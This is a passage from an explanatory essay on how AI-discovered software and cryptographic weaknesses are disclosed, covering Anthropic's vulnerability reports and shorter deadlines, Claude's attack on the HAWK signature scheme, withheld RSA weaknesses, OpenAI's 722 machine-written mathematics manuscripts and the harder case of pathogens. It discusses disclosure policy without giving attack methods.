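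Some of these reports probably require no fix. Outside security firms had checked only 1,862 of the 5,087. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unchecked findings. The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals fell between October and November because many reported findings turned out to duplicate the company's other findings.

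Human checking is also slow at Anthropic's end. Its models had found 37,966 possible flaws by November, and the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to confirm findings. The new service, OSS Scanner, avoids this delay by sending reports to maintainers without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says it is meant for projects that already keep up with confirmed reports of serious flaws.

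This moves the checking to the maintainers who sign up. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the example of curl, a widely used data-transfer program. Of 34 reports, curl's maintainers rejected 19 as not security flaws, confirmed six as minor, and had nine left to assess. One project is a small sample, but it suggests that the 94% figure doesn't apply to unreviewed reports.

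VulnCheck's main criticism is that Anthropic's public ledger marks only 217 flaws as fixed, out of nearly 38,000 findings. That comparison is unfair because most of the findings have never reached anyone who could fix them. VulnCheck's criticism of the gap between the ledger's 217 and the dashboard's 629 is stronger, because outsiders can't explain the gap from the published data. Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment when *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the criticism.

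### Deadlines for overloaded maintainers

A deadline works well against a company that could repair a flaw but would rather spend the money elsewhere, because the company wants to avoid the embarrassment of publication. It is much less effective with a volunteer who is already working as fast as she can.

Suppose a software maintainer can repair two serious flaws a week and receives 30 reports on the same day. With a 90-day deadline, she can repair about 25 before Anthropic publishes the rest. With a 30-day deadline, she can repair about eight, and attackers can read the reports on the other 22.

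Anthropic tries to avoid this by agreeing on a pace with a maintainer before it sends a large batch. If it sent her eight reports a month, she could meet every deadline, but the last few would reach her only in the fourth month. The deadline runs from the day of the report, so it doesn't limit how long a flaw can wait before then. If rediscovery is now so likely that 90 days is too long to keep a reported flaw private, it is also a danger for the thousands of findings still waiting for review. The shorter deadlines reduce only the delay after the report, and the delay before it may often be longer.

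The first reason for the shorter limits, that AI speeds up repairs, is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's note on the dashboard that patches take a long time to create. Many maintainers may not yet use AI to write patches, and someone still has to test and release each one.

Anthropic has had trouble enforcing even its old 90-day deadline. In November it was still holding some serious reports that had passed that deadline, and it gave those maintainers another 30 days before publication. Zorz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws had already gone unrepaired for more than three times the new 30-day limit. Waiting was probably better than publishing a batch of serious, unrepaired flaws at once. But if Anthropic often extends its deadlines, companies that could act faster will take them less seriously.

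Publishing an unrepaired flaw lets users switch off the affected feature or watch for attacks, and attackers may already know about the flaw. So far, few attackers seem to have used Claude's discoveries. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two. That count excludes undetected attacks, but the low number gives some support to letting maintainers deal with the worst flaws first instead of holding every report to the same date.

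### HAWK

The flaws described so far are mistakes in programs. Claude has also found weaknesses in the mathematical design of ciphers. A programmer can't patch these weaknesses, so fixing them requires redesigning the cipher and replacing the old version everywhere people use it.

HAWK was a design for *digital signatures*, which let a computer verify who sent a message. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers. NIST was considering it as a US standard, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. One researcher, who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, gave it occasional guidance. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

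Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the result in June 2026 and gave advance copies of the work to the US government and industry partners. The designers helped verify the result, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). On 28 July Anthropic published the full paper with demonstration code, and a member of the team announced it on NIST's public forum. Daniel Apon, an outside cryptographer, replied within hours that the result held up. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

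Publishing the paper in full was an easy choice because nobody was using HAWK, so attackers had no real system to break into and no user had to install a fix. NIST also holds its competitions in public so that people will find such weaknesses before a design becomes a standard, and the experts judging HAWK needed the details to decide how much of it could be saved.

Keeping the attack secret for longer would probably have achieved little. A second, weaker attack on HAWK, which used different mathematics, appeared in an anonymous preprint dated 17 July. Hengyi Luo later claimed the work on the NIST forum and said that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had produced it with minimal human guidance.

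Anthropic ended its July announcement by asking what researchers should do if a model broke a cipher that people were relying on, and suggested that universities, governments and industry would need to work out the answer together.

### Weaknesses in ciphers already in use

In early November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in old 1024-bit RSA cryptography, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (November 2026). One affects older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns breaking 1024-bit keys in bulk. It is unclear how much technical detail DeepMind released.

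This case falls between HAWK and a cipher in general use. RSA is one of the main methods that protect internet traffic, but 1024-bit keys are short and outdated. Most people who still have one can replace it with a longer key without knowing how the attack works, so a warning that omits the method is useful to them. It is less useful to owners of old devices that can't accept a new key.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose, and restricted access to the findings. They were not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

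Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had called for an immediate move to *post-quantum* cryptography, newer standards based on different mathematics that these weaknesses don't affect. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) shows that eight large technology companies supported the call.

Anthropic therefore published working code for its attack on HAWK but revealed almost nothing about these weaknesses. The different treatment makes sense because HAWK's designers removed the danger in a day by withdrawing the scheme, whereas replacing the cryptography used across the internet will take years. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which have accelerated their plans, don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. A 30-day deadline would be reckless here, and the companies gave no date for publication.

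Replacing the cryptography also won't protect encrypted files that have already been stolen, because their owners can't re-encrypt the thieves' copies. *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (Chan, 2026) reported the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. If the withheld weaknesses would help someone read such files, publishing them could do harm long after everyone had changed systems. HAWK didn't pose this problem because it is a signature scheme, and breaking one lets an attacker forge new messages but doesn't reveal old ones.

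The weaknesses may still not stay secret. The two companies found weaknesses separately, although they haven't said whether they found the same ones, and they acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. People briefed in confidence have also given hints. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and that organizations should assume anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography could be at risk, according to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*. This advice helps defenders, but other researchers can also use it to decide where to look.

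Outsiders can't check the discovery. The companies didn't offer a mathematical proof like Google's, so the public has to rely on them, the government and the firms they briefed. The NSA's response is good evidence that the problem is real, but it doesn't show how bad the problem is or who could exploit it.

### Checking 722 mathematics manuscripts

Many AI discoveries are harmless, but people still have to check whether they are correct. With the HAWK paper, Anthropic published a second attack, on a weakened version of the standard cipher AES, which researchers use for study. Claude found this attack in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was quicker to check because they could run it and see that it worked.

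OpenAI created a much larger checking problem on 6 October 2026, when it posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They solved or made progress on 372 problems. The model had attempted about 4,000, mostly from a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Nobody could have read all 722 by then, so the three withdrawals don't measure the error rate.

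About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). For those, a mathematician mainly has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one the manuscript describes. The other 400 or so need a human reader or a new computer proof. If each took as much work as the AES attack, checking them would take one person more than 60 years. Anthropic's researchers were not cryptographers, so specialists would be faster, but specialists also have other work.

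A computer check can show that a theorem is true, but not that it is safe to publish. It is unclear whether anyone reviewed the 722 manuscripts for hazards before OpenAI posted them. Most pure mathematics poses little danger, so a light review would have been reasonable. But RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography depend on certain problems in number theory being hard to solve, and a paper describing a faster way to solve one of them could look like ordinary mathematics. The December statement shows that OpenAI withholds some results of this kind, but not how it chooses them.

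Such a review could be much quicker than checking the proofs. A cryptographer could pick out the few manuscripts that bear on problems used in ciphers and examine only those closely. The reviewer might still miss a dangerous result if its connection with a cipher was indirect, especially with hundreds of manuscripts to sort.

### Discoveries without a patch

Coordinated disclosure relies on conditions that software usually meets. Somebody is responsible for the program and can change it, so a finder who sets a deadline puts pressure on a person who is able to act. Every copy is much the same, so one patch works for all of them, and users can download it within minutes.

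A new pathogen or toxin may meet none of these conditions. The human body has no maintainer, so a deadline would put pressure on nobody. A vaccine or antidote may be impossible to make. If one is possible, scientists have to develop and test it, factories have to produce it, and health workers have to get it to each person. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, developed unusually fast, took most of a year to reach the public. People also can't switch off the part of the body that a toxin attacks, as they can switch off a faulty program.

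The closest equivalents to a patch protect people indirectly. DNA makers can update their screening software, as they did during the ten months Microsoft's team kept its findings quiet, and governments can improve detectors or stockpile treatments. These measures make an attack harder to prepare or easier to survive, but they leave people as vulnerable to the substance as before. Someone who found a new toxin could reasonably wait for screening companies to add it to their lists before publishing, but that alone would not make its structure safe to release, because an attacker might be able to make the toxin without ordering from those companies.
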